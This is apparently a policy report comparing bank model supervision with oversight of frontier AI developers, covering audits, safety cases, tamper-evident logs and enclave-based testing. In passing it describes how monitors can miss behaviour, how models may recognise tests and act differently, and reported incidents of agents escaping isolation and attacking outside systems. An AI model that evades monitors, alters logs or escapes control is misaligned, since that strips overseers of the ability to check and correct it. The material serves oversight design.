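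The unexpected financial crisis caused part of the rise. But a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity also led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, after allowing for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them. A correct model should be breached on one day in 100 however risky the bank is, so the extra breaches suggest that weakened banks were understating their risk, not just taking more of it. The link between lost equity and breaches was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress.

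The zones also seem to have influenced banks' behaviour. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank in the green zone has a lot to lose from one more breach, while a bank in the yellow zone has already incurred much of the penalty. The quality of models is unlikely to drop sharply between four breaches and five, so the difference probably isn't just due to some banks having bad models that stayed bad.

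A bank can understate its risk through modeling choices that are each easy to defend to an examiner, such as how many years of past prices to include. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods.

### Cruder rules as a backstop

Supervisors have responded partly by comparing banks with one another. From 2009, American regulators collected quarterly risk estimates from the largest banks for loans the banks shared, and Plosser and Santos used this data. Britain's regulator asked banks to assess the same hypothetical set of loans. Examiners can use outliers to decide where to look, even if they couldn't have made the estimates themselves. But comparison can't reveal an error that all the banks make, and Plosser and Santos warn that banks may start to report what they expect the others to report.

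The leverage ratio does not use banks' models. It divides a bank's capital by its total assets and certain other commitments, without risk weights. With a minimum of 3 per cent, a bank with €100 billion of these assets and commitments needs €3 billion of capital, even if its model estimates almost no risk. The drawback, as with the 1988 rules, is that the capital requirement reflects differences in risk poorly. Under the leverage ratio, a government bond requires as much capital as a loan of the same size to a failing company.

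An output floor lets banks keep their models but limits how much the models can reduce their capital requirements. Under the international standard agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans with a standard weight of 100 per cent, and its model puts its risk-weighted assets at €50 billion. The floor raises that figure to €72.5 billion, so at 8 per cent the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion. The supervisor can apply the floor without knowing whether the model is flawed, but a bank whose loans really are that safe then needs as much capital as one that has understated its risk.

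The European Union's 2024 legislation set the floor at 50 per cent in 2025 and raises it in steps to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans. Britain's regulator announced in January 2025 that its version would start in January 2027 and also reach the full level in 2030. Both already enforce a minimum leverage ratio, which is 3 per cent in the EU and 3.25 per cent in Britain, where banks can exclude deposits at the central bank from the calculation. The United States sets a 3 per cent minimum for large banks, with an extra buffer for the very largest.

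In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further by removing banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from things like fraud and system failures, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. On 1 December the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress she expected a final vote on the proposal that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

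Regulators can simplify capital rules without making them stricter, because how much capital to require is a separate decision from whether to trust the banks' models. The proposals as a whole would reduce the highest-quality capital that the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8 per cent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*.

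### What carries over to AI developers

A bank's model makes a prediction every trading day, and the supervisor learns the next day whether it was right. Catastrophic AI failures are too rare to check developers' risk estimates this way. Suppose five developers each claim that their system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true chance is 1 in 100. They would still have a 60 per cent chance of operating for ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 95 per cent if the claim were true. A supervisor who began with even odds on the claim would be only 61 per cent sure of it after ten years without a catastrophe, and could not reasonably wait for better evidence.

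Banks' backtesting records were also less helpful than they look, because backtests count ordinary bad days rather than the disasters that destroy banks. Clean results before 2007 were a poor guide to what followed. Similarly, an AI developer with few minor incidents may have a well-controlled system, or the system may not yet have met the conditions in which its controls fail.

Supervisors of AI systems have an advantage over bank supervisors because they can run more tests, whereas nobody can create more trading days. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor misses 1 per cent of attempts at some harmful behaviour, but it actually misses 2 per cent. With 250 planted attempts and the same cut-off of five misses, the monitor would pass 44 per cent of the time, just as the faulty bank model does. With 2,500 attempts, the supervisor could set the cut-off at 34 misses. A monitor as good as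 claimed would then fail about 5 per cent of the time, and the worse one would pass less than 1 per cent of the time. But an AI system may recognise a planted attempt and behave differently, whereas counting a bank's breaches doesn't affect the market.

The evidence on incentives applies to AI better than the backtest does. If a developer's duties depend on its own estimate of risk, the estimate will probably drift downwards even if nobody lies. Developers also make many defensible choices, such as which scaffold to use in a capability test and how long to let the model try. The pressure to produce a low estimate will be greatest when a rival has just released a better model or when a result is close to a legal threshold, so a supervisor should rely least on the developer's figures in those cases. The supervisor could limit such choices by fixing the methods before anyone knows the results.

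The interest rates banks charged revealed what they really thought of their borrowers, and examiners could also look for similar evidence from AI developers. If a developer reported that its monitor was reliable, but its engineers still checked the monitor's work by hand on the most sensitive projects, the engineers' behaviour would be better evidence than the report.

Comparing developers is harder than comparing banks, because two banks can lend to the same company while each developer builds its own system. A supervisor could adapt the hypothetical-loan exercise by giving every developer the same piece of code, with known faults, and asking each to estimate the risk. This would show which developers tend to be optimistic, but the estimates could also differ because some developers guessed that the code was a test.

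The counterpart of an output floor would be a set of minimum duties, such as strong security and outside testing, for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer's own assessment could add to these duties but not remove them. Some developers would have to meet them for harmless models, but examiners wouldn't have to win an argument about a risk assessment they can't fully check.

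Even a well-chosen minimum would protect the public less in AI than in banking. If a bank's model is wrong, the bank's capital can still absorb the loss, and supervisors can ask for more capital when they trust the model less. Money set aside by an AI developer could compensate some victims, but it wouldn't stop a system that had escaped control. Supervisors therefore have more reason to look at how a developer builds and controls its systems before anything goes wrong. Bank supervisors also look at how banks build and control their risk models, and American regulators issued new guidance on this in 2026.

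## Verifying how a system was built instead of judging what it can do

An examiner can learn a good deal from how a bank built and tested its risk model without deciding whether the model's estimates are right. Process verification applies this idea to AI. Examiners check how a developer built, tested and controlled a system instead of judging the system itself. They may be unable to tell whether AI-written monitoring software contains a hidden flaw, but they can find out who reviewed it, which tests it passed and what the company does when the software fails.

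### Rules on technology, outcomes and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer, sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A government can tell firms which methods to use, which results to achieve, or how to plan and manage their work. It could use any of these kinds of rule to try to prevent AI agents from attacking computers outside a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

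| Rule on | What the rule might require | What the supervisor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Run every test on machines with no internet connection | Which method works, and that it suits every developer |
| Outcomes | No agent may attack an outside computer | How to detect an attack and trace it to a developer |
| Management | Work out how agents might get out, choose controls, test them and keep records | How to tell a serious plan from a paper exercise |

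Coglianese and Lazer thought technology rules suit industries whose firms are similar enough for one method to work for all of them. Rules on outcomes suit harms that officials can measure at a reasonable cost. Management rules are most useful when firms differ a lot and officials can't easily measure outcomes, because each firm can use its own knowledge to find its risks.

Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum applied this to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argued that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, and that management rules would work more like a leash, which allows some freedom as long as somebody holds it. The argument from variety is strongest for AI in general, which ranges from medical scanners to shopping recommendations. It is weaker for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and a supervisor could write separate technical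 requirements for each. Their best reason for using management rules is that the worst outcomes are rare and hard to measure beforehand.

Management rules rely on the firm knowing more than the supervisor about how to reduce its risks. A chemical plant's engineers usually know more, but an AI developer's engineers may not when the system exceeds its examiners' expertise.

### Making a deployment supervisable

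Examiners could read a bank's old credit scorecard, which was a short list of weighted factors. Juneja and Sane (2026) point out in *Supervising what you cannot inspect* that banks now rent AI models that change continually and that even the banks can't fully inspect. Juneja and Sane expect that if supervisors respond by demanding more documents, banks will choose the models that are easiest to document or put off using AI.

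Juneja and Sane prefer rules on outcomes, but only where the outcome is observable and attributable to a cause, and the harm can be reversed or compensated. Regulators normally ask whether an activity meets these conditions and choose their rules accordingly. Juneja and Sane's new idea is that whether an AI system meets them depends largely on how engineers set it up. A regulator can therefore require firms to build systems that meet the conditions.

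The firm would log every decision, along with the version of the system that made it, the information the system used, and whether a person overruled it. It would also limit what the system may do, try updates on a few cases first, and keep a tested way to return to the previous version. It would test the system too, for example by submitting two loan applications that differ only in details hinting at the applicant's race. Supervisors would collect their own test cases from incidents and complaints at all firms and run them on every important system.

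Their main example is a bank deciding how to chase overdue debts. Text messages and automated calls are cheap, while calls from staff work better but cost more. The bank uses a model to reserve staff calls for the borrowers most likely to start paying again because of one. The model keeps retraining itself to increase the number of accounts recovered per rupee spent, which is only a rough measure of what the bank wants. Examiners who reviewed it every quarter might discover a problem only after it had affected thousands of borrowers.

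Under Juneja and Sane's scheme, the bank would keep a small share of accounts on its old method while the model handled the rest. Suppose the model recovers more accounts overall, but one group of borrowers gets fewer calls from staff and falls further behind. The bank could see from its logs both the gap and which version of the model caused it. It could return to the old method the same day, without anyone explaining the model's reasoning.

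The more accounts the bank leaves on the old method, the smaller the problem it can detect. Suppose it has 100,000 overdue accounts, leaves 5,000 on the old method, and finds that 30 per cent of those borrowers start paying again. If the neglected group makes up a tenth of all borrowers, only 500 of its members are in the comparison, and the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The bank would notice if the model's recovery rate for the group was 22 per cent, but could easily mistake 27 per cent for chance. Repayments take weeks to arrive, so the bank could spot the drop in calls much earlier than the drop in money. Returning to the old method would protect later borrowers but wouldn't repair the credit records of those who had already defaulted.

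A developer could treat its AI-written monitor much the same way. It could run the previous monitor alongside the new one, log which version raised each alert, and plant some dangerous behaviour to see which monitor detects it. Examiners could compare the results without reading the code. But they would learn little about behaviour that both monitors miss, because no log would record it.

Some harms also can't be reversed. If a model copies itself to a computer outside the company, restoring the old monitor won't retrieve the copy. Juneja and Sane would keep process rules for harms that are irreversible or affect many firms at once. They would require automatic cut-offs, limits on what systems can do alone, a variety of models so that they don't all fail together, and rehearsed backup plans.

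### What American bank examiners now check

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on how banks should manage their models. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as letter SR 26-2. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. Regulators won't criticise a bank for not following the guidance. They planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

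The updated advice therefore covered the models examiners understood best but not the ones they understood least. In September, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. State regulators had published more detailed questions for their own examiners earlier that month, and the OCC did the same for federal examiners in November.

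State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). On 16 September, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide for their examiners. The guide starts with eight questions about where a firm uses AI, including through its suppliers, according to Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Examiners then ask for an inventory of the firm's AI systems and the purpose of each one. An optional worksheet sorts uses into low, moderate and high risk by factors such as the effect on consumers, human oversight and the harm an error could cause.

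When state examiners review an AI agent, they look at what it has permission to do, when a person must approve its actions, what it logs, whether the firm can undo its actions and whether staff can shut it down. The CSBS guide creates no new legal duties, and each state agency decides how far to use it, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026).

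On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave federal examiners a framework for evaluating banks' everyday use of AI. A recent executive order had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, so the framework also covers fairly ordinary software. The OCC advises that controls could increase with the potential consequences of a failure, and that banks may classify uses by consequence, autonomy and human oversight instead of technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

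The OCC groups 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. An examiner looking at a payment agent would ask what the bank allows it to do, what would happen if it made a mistake, what would stop it, who is watching it, how the bank would recover, and what evidence there is that the controls still work. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk, from Tier 4, the lowest, where people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

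Examiners are also to look closely at human oversight. According to the National Law Review (2026), the OCC notes that reviewers may need expertise, information, time and authority to reject or halt an action, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. Examiners could check this in the bank's logs. If reviewers almost never overrule an agent and usually approve its actions within seconds, humans probably have much less control than the bank's policy describes.

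The OCC also recognises that checking a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier keeps changing it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring rare events is worthwhile because an agent that handles 99.9 per cent of payments correctly can still do a lot of damage with the rest.

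The OCC set no mandatory scoring formula and created no new requirements, so it is unclear how much examiners can require. It expects to revise the framework regularly. It prepared the document with help from AI, though a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

Banks are mostly customers of AI developers, so bank examiners can see what a rented model did at the bank but usually can't see how the developer trained it. The ranking by consequence and autonomy would still be useful at a developer, because its staff can list how they use models internally. A model that summarises meetings could go in the lowest tier, while one that can change the monitoring software should go in the highest. Examiners could assign these tiers largely by reading a list of each model's permissions. But the list may not show everything a model could do, because a capable agent can find unplanned uses for its permissions,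 as OpenAI's agents did when they turned part of a software store into a message board.

### A process audit of a frontier developer

A list of permissions shows what a company intends to allow, but examiners have to audit the company to find out what it does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need to interview staff and see confidential information, such as training processes and records of how the company uses its computing power. A public examiner with legal powers could use the same methods.

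Suppose a developer claims that an engineer reviews every change a model makes to the monitor before the change takes effect. Examiners should first ask what the developer means by "review", which might mean that someone read the code and ran the tests, or only that someone clicked a button. They should also ask which versions of the monitor the claim covers and whether it includes emergency repairs, which staff are most likely to make without a review.

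Examiners then need a complete list of changes. They should take their sample from the system that records changes to the software, because every case in the company's file of reviews will have had a review. Suppose the system lists 2,000 changes, and examiners pick 60 at random and find a proper review for each. This makes it unlikely that engineers often skip reviews, but if 20 of the 2,000 changes had gone live without one, there would still be a 54 per cent chance that the sample contained none of them. Examiners should therefore also check every emergency repair and every change made just before a product launch.

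The records also show how long reviews took. If an engineer approved 900 lines of code in 40 seconds, an examiner can see that something is wrong without understanding the code. Interviews can help explain why it happened. Examiners might ask several engineers separately how they review a change, when they last rejected one and what happens if a review would delay a launch. If their answers all differ from the written policy in the same way, the policy probably doesn't describe how people work.

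This kind of audit closes the information gap well. It also reduces the skill gap, because checking that a review happened takes less expertise than doing the review. The capability gap remains, because the engineers may have followed the policy every time and still been unable to understand the code they approved. Examiners could at least find out whether they could by asking them to explain a few of the changes.

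Brundage and colleagues would audit the whole company instead of one model at a time, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside uses it and because weak security or poor management can undo good technical work. Their audits would cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. For example, a finding about the monitor might lapse when a new model starts writing the monitor. Auditors would periodically repeat slow, detailed checks on matters such as management, and use software to track whatever changes daily.

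To tell readers how far they can rely on an audit, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
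| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would prevent a company from presenting a short visit as a full investigation. But even at the level that Brundage and colleagues recommend for the most advanced developers, an auditor can't rule out that the company has deceived them about something important. This is a large gap, although auditors in other industries also rely to some extent on what clients tell them. A supervisor with legal powers might narrow it by punishing false statements or inspecting without notice. Some records could also come with technical proof that nobody has altered them.

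*Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would probably gain work from the proposal, but the co-authors are also among the few people with experience of what companies let outsiders see.

### Safety cases

An audit checks whether a company does what it claims, but the company might follow a policy that doesn't make anyone safer. A safety case is meant to address this by giving a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people, and other industries also use them.

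The writer starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For example, a developer might claim that it can safely let its agents work overnight. It could argue that the monitor detects dangerous behaviour, that an alert reaches a staff member within five minutes, that this person can stop the agents, and that the agents can't do serious harm in the meantime. Test results might support the claim about the monitor, and a drill might support the claim that the staff member can stop the agents. Examiners can challenge any step and check for themselves how the steps fit together.

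*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four ways a developer could argue that its system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability becomes harder to argue as models improve. Good behaviour is hard to demonstrate with tests that a model can recognise, and relying on AI advisers risks being circular. For now, arguments about controls are probably the easiest for examiners to check, because many of them concern ordinary software and staff.

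Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If a safety case needs five claims to be true, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. A developer can avoid this by offering separate arguments for the same conclusion, as long as those arguments don't share a weak assumption.

A supervisor could require a safety case before release or at set points during training. Requiring one during training makes sense if a half-trained model already has access to the company's systems. But a developer can't yet describe exactly what a model will be able to do after more training, so the safety case would have to cover a range of abilities and explain when the developer would stop training.

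The main danger is that people write the safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the dangerous design that caused the fire.

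Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its reports with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested renaming them "risk cases" so that the writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety.

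Experts of the time could have understood the Nimrod's fault, so the failure was not due to a lack of expertise. Even an examiner who only counted the unresolved hazards would have had good reason to stop the sign-off. A supervisor of AI developers should therefore ask for the list of unresolved problems before reading the argument for release, and pay someone to write the strongest case against it.

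### Whether process rules have worked

The best evidence in favour of management rules comes from pollution regulation. During the 1980s and 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare factories in these states with factories elsewhere. She found that the planning laws reduced toxic releases by around 30 per cent, but the effect was no longer apparent after about six years.

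The planning itself evidently helped, since it led factories to find savings they had overlooked. The effect may have faded because the factories made the easy improvements first, or because planning became routine. In either case, a supervisor should probably expect less from a developer's tenth risk plan than from its first. The factories also reported their own releases, so some of the improvement might not have been real.

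Food safety plans have a good record too, though it is harder to interpret. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify where food could become contaminated, set limits such as a minimum temperature, and record whether they kept to them. In the first year, inspectors found *Salmonella* on about 11 per cent of chickens from large plants, compared with 20 per cent in an earlier survey. But the department had also set limits on *Salmonella* itself and tested for it, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the plans.

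The US Food and Drug Administration went further with software. In 2017, it chose nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, to pilot a scheme that would certify firms instead of examining each of their products. A firm with a strong record on quality and safety might then have released some medical software with a shorter review or none. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a scheme properly. The pilot therefore provides little evidence on whether certified firms make safer products, but it shows that supervisors may need new legal authority before they can rely on checks of a firm's processes.

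Process rules worked best where people could measure the results and already understood the cause of the harm. Enough heat kills *Salmonella*, so a meat plant's temperature records are good evidence that its food is safe. By contrast, nobody has shown that any particular training method reliably produces a trustworthy AI model, so even a perfect record of the training would not establish that the model is trustworthy.

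### When nobody knows which process is safe

The central objection to process verification is that neither the supervisor nor the developer may know which processes make a system safe. In that case, examiners can confirm only that the developer followed its own plan, and they may do harm if the public mistakes compliance with the plan for evidence of safety. A developer could also put so much effort into the processes examiners check that it neglects better ones.

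The objection is largely right about training, and about using good process as a reason to declare a model safe. It is a less convincing reason to abandon process verification, because examiners can identify a bad process without a theory of safe training. They can recognize that a company skipped a test, or that 40 seconds is too little time for an engineer to review 900 lines. A supervisor has good grounds to delay a release if an audit finds such failures, but a clean audit is much weaker grounds to allow one.

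The stronger reply is that limits on use and the ability to reverse a decision require much less knowledge than a judgement about the system's inner workings. Suppose an agent can take at most *r* actions an hour, staff need at most *d* hours to notice a problem and stop it, and no single action can do more than *m* in damage. The total damage can't exceed

*r* × *d* × *m*.

This formula doesn't depend on why the agent might misbehave or how likely it is to. If an agent can make 5,000 changes an hour to a company's software and staff need six hours to stop it, it could make 30,000 changes. A cap of 50 an hour would reduce that to 300, which people could check and undo by hand. Examiners can test the cap by trying to exceed it.

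However, any of the three numbers can be wrong. A single change that switches off the monitor could be disastrous, so *m* is small only if the company blocks such actions or requires a person to approve each one. Staff may take months to notice a subtle fault, which makes *d* very large. The company could compensate by making the agent's permissions expire every week unless someone has checked a sample of its work. *r* has to cover all the agents together, because capping each agent separately does little to limit a thousand of them.

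The limits also have to hold against the system they restrain. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face, so an examiner who had only confirmed that the company had an isolation policy would have been badly misled. Some of the capability gap remains, because a system may find a way around a barrier that no person would think of. But a barrier can be far simpler than the model behind it, and experts understand a machine with no network connection much better than they understand what a frontier model has learned.

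Limits cost money, and a developer that runs its agents slowly may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies also tend to lose the ability to reverse a decision over time. If the AI-written monitor works well for a year, the company may stop maintaining the old one and move the engineers who understood it to other jobs. It could then have a written plan for switching back that nobody can carry out. Examiners should therefore ask the company to switch back for a day, with little warning, and watch what happens.

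If nobody can check a system, a supervisor could reasonably allow the uses whose maximum damage is known and which the company has recently shown it can reverse, and refuse the rest until someone finds better evidence. Examiners would still depend on the company's logs to know whether the agents had stayed within their limits between visits, and the company, or an agent with enough access, might be able to change those logs.

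## Signed records and hardware that vouch for development steps

A developer can keep its logs to itself and still make them very hard for anyone, including its own staff and AI agents, to change unnoticed. Soon after making each record, it sends the supervisor a short code calculated from that record. If anyone alters the record later, it will no longer match the code. The method takes little computing power, and websites and software companies have relied on it for years.

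### Committing to a record without showing it

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a developer tests its AI-written monitor in March, and the monitor catches 91 per cent of the dangerous behaviour. The developer sends the supervisor a hash of the test report. If someone changes 91 to 98 before an examiner asks for the report in June, the report's hash won't match the one the supervisor holds. The supervisor can't work out the result from the hash alone, as long as the developer adds a long random number to the report before hashing it. Without that number, an examiner who could guess the rest of the report could hash a version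 for each possible result and see which one matched.

A hash doesn't show who made the report, so the developer also adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software calculates the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. The developer then can't easily deny having signed the report, unless it can show that somebody stole the private key.

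A large developer might make thousands of records an hour. It can commit to all of them at once with an append-only log, a list that people can add to but can't otherwise change without detection. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe such a log for the certificates that identify websites. Software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. If four entries have the hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and *H* is the hash function, the root is

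*H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the developer gives the examiner the entry and two hashes, *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*). The examiner hashes the entry to get *c*, combines *c* with *d*, combines the result with *H*(*a*, *b*), and checks that the answer equals the root the supervisor stored earlier.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about one million, the proof therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. The examiner can check it instantly without seeing any other entry.

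Whenever the log grows, its root changes, and the developer has to show that the new log still begins with all the old entries in their original order. For a log of a million entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes. A developer that had deleted or altered an old entry could not produce those hashes.

A dishonest developer could still keep two logs and show one to the supervisor and the other to outside evaluators. Laurie and colleagues' method doesn't prevent this, so the supervisor and the evaluators should compare the roots they received. A draft internet standard, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), goes further by having other parties check and sign each version of a log, and sometimes keep a copy. A supervisor could do the same for developers' logs.

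### A record for each step of development

Software companies sign records of the source code and tools they used to build a program, so that customers can detect tampering. In 2023, Google proposed using the same methods for machine-learning models. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, and users recompute the hashes before they run the model. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that people who downloaded a model from a public site previously had no indication that it matched the one its makers had trained.

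When a developer shows examiners test results, the examiners need to know which version of the model the developer tested. If the report contains the model's hash, they can compare it with the hash of the model on the developer's servers. If the hashes differ, the developer tested a different version, such as last year's.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists facts that a developer could sign during training and at release. A supervisor could extend the list to cover all of development.

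| Step | What the developer records | Who should sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Hashes and versions of the data sets, the filters used, and the rules for sampling | The system that ran the filters, and the head of the data team |
| Training | Code, settings, software versions, type of chip, and start and end times | The training system |
| Checkpoints | A hash of each copy of the model saved during training | The training system |
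| Safety tests | Hashes of the model and the test, with all results, including abandoned runs | Whoever ran the test |
| Release | Hashes of the released files, the model's permissions, and any unresolved problems | A named executive |

The supervisor would only need to keep the log's latest root, the time it arrived, and the public keys of everyone entitled to sign, not the records themselves. Storing one root an hour would take about 280 kilobytes a year, and a thief would learn nothing useful from the roots. But a hash can't restore a lost record, so the law would have to require developers to keep the originals and penalise them for any they couldn't produce.

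The value of a signed record depends on who signs it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, attributes every signed claim to a particular person or organisation, whom others may or may not trust. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype, the training platform signs the record automatically, so the engineer who submitted the job can't alter it before it is signed. This is a useful check on individual engineers but a weaker one on a developer that owns the platform. CoSAI also recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between.

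Checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of space, so *SciCheck* (2026) combines the checkpoints from each epoch, or pass through the training data, into a single root and then keeps only the parts chosen for checking. The root proves that the checkpoints existed when it was created, but showing that the recorded training produced them requires a different kind of proof.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes software that links the records of development steps. The software hashes each step's inputs and outputs, and the signed record of each step also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. An examiner could therefore trace a released model back through its tests and training to the original data, and would notice if a step was missing or out of order. In trials that adapted small existing language models to new tasks, the software added less than 8 per cent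 overhead to training.

A developer could also block a model automatically if its records are incomplete. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks the signatures and scans the files, then admits the model, rejects it or holds it for a person to review. A supervisor could require every model to pass such a gate before it gets access to the monitoring software. So far Tan and colleagues have only described the gate and how they would test it.

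### How a chip can report what it is running

A signature shows who made a claim, but the developer could still sign a test result that it had invented. It would be better if the computer that ran the test could prove which software it had used and sign the result itself. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, makes this possible by providing a protected part of the computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The computer can prove to an outsider which software the enclave is running, a process called remote attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

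1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The computer's owner can switch the enclave off but can't read its data.
3. The computer hashes each layer of software before running it, from the most basic code up to the program that will do the work.
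4. The enclave creates its own pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the enclave's public key and the hashes of the software.
5. An outsider, such as an examiner, uses the maker's certificate to check that a genuine chip signed the report. The report must also include a random number that the examiner has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
6. The examiner compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running. If they match, the examiner encrypts the data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

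The last comparison is useful only if the examiner knows what the expected software does. Ideally, its developers publish the source code, and anyone who builds the program from it gets the same hashes. Examiners who lack the skill to do this could ask several independent experts to do it.

All of this requires trusting the chip maker. If its certification keys leaked, a thief could certify a fake chip and sign reports about software that never ran. The maker also keeps some of the chip's most basic code secret, so outsiders have to trust that too. Researchers have published weaknesses in several makers' hardware, so examiners should reject reports from versions with known faults.

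Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could cheat its customers only by colluding with the chip maker, which seems unlikely. That reassures a hospital that rents computers, but it is less reassuring to a supervisor when the developer owns the cloud and designs its own chips. The supervisor could insist on another company's chips for important tests.

### Tests that neither side can read

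Developers don't want to hand over their models' weights, and supervisors don't want developers to see their tests and train on them. An enclave can keep both the weights and the tests secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work.

First, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test. An enclave then starts up and publishes a report on its own software. After both the developer and the auditor check the report, the developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in a sealed-off area, and produces one overall result. It signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test, publishes the statement in a log, and shuts down. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer learns nothing about the test except the score.

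The developer can later run the model for customers in another enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Customers then know the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested. A supervisor could use this check to detect a developer that had one model tested and released another.

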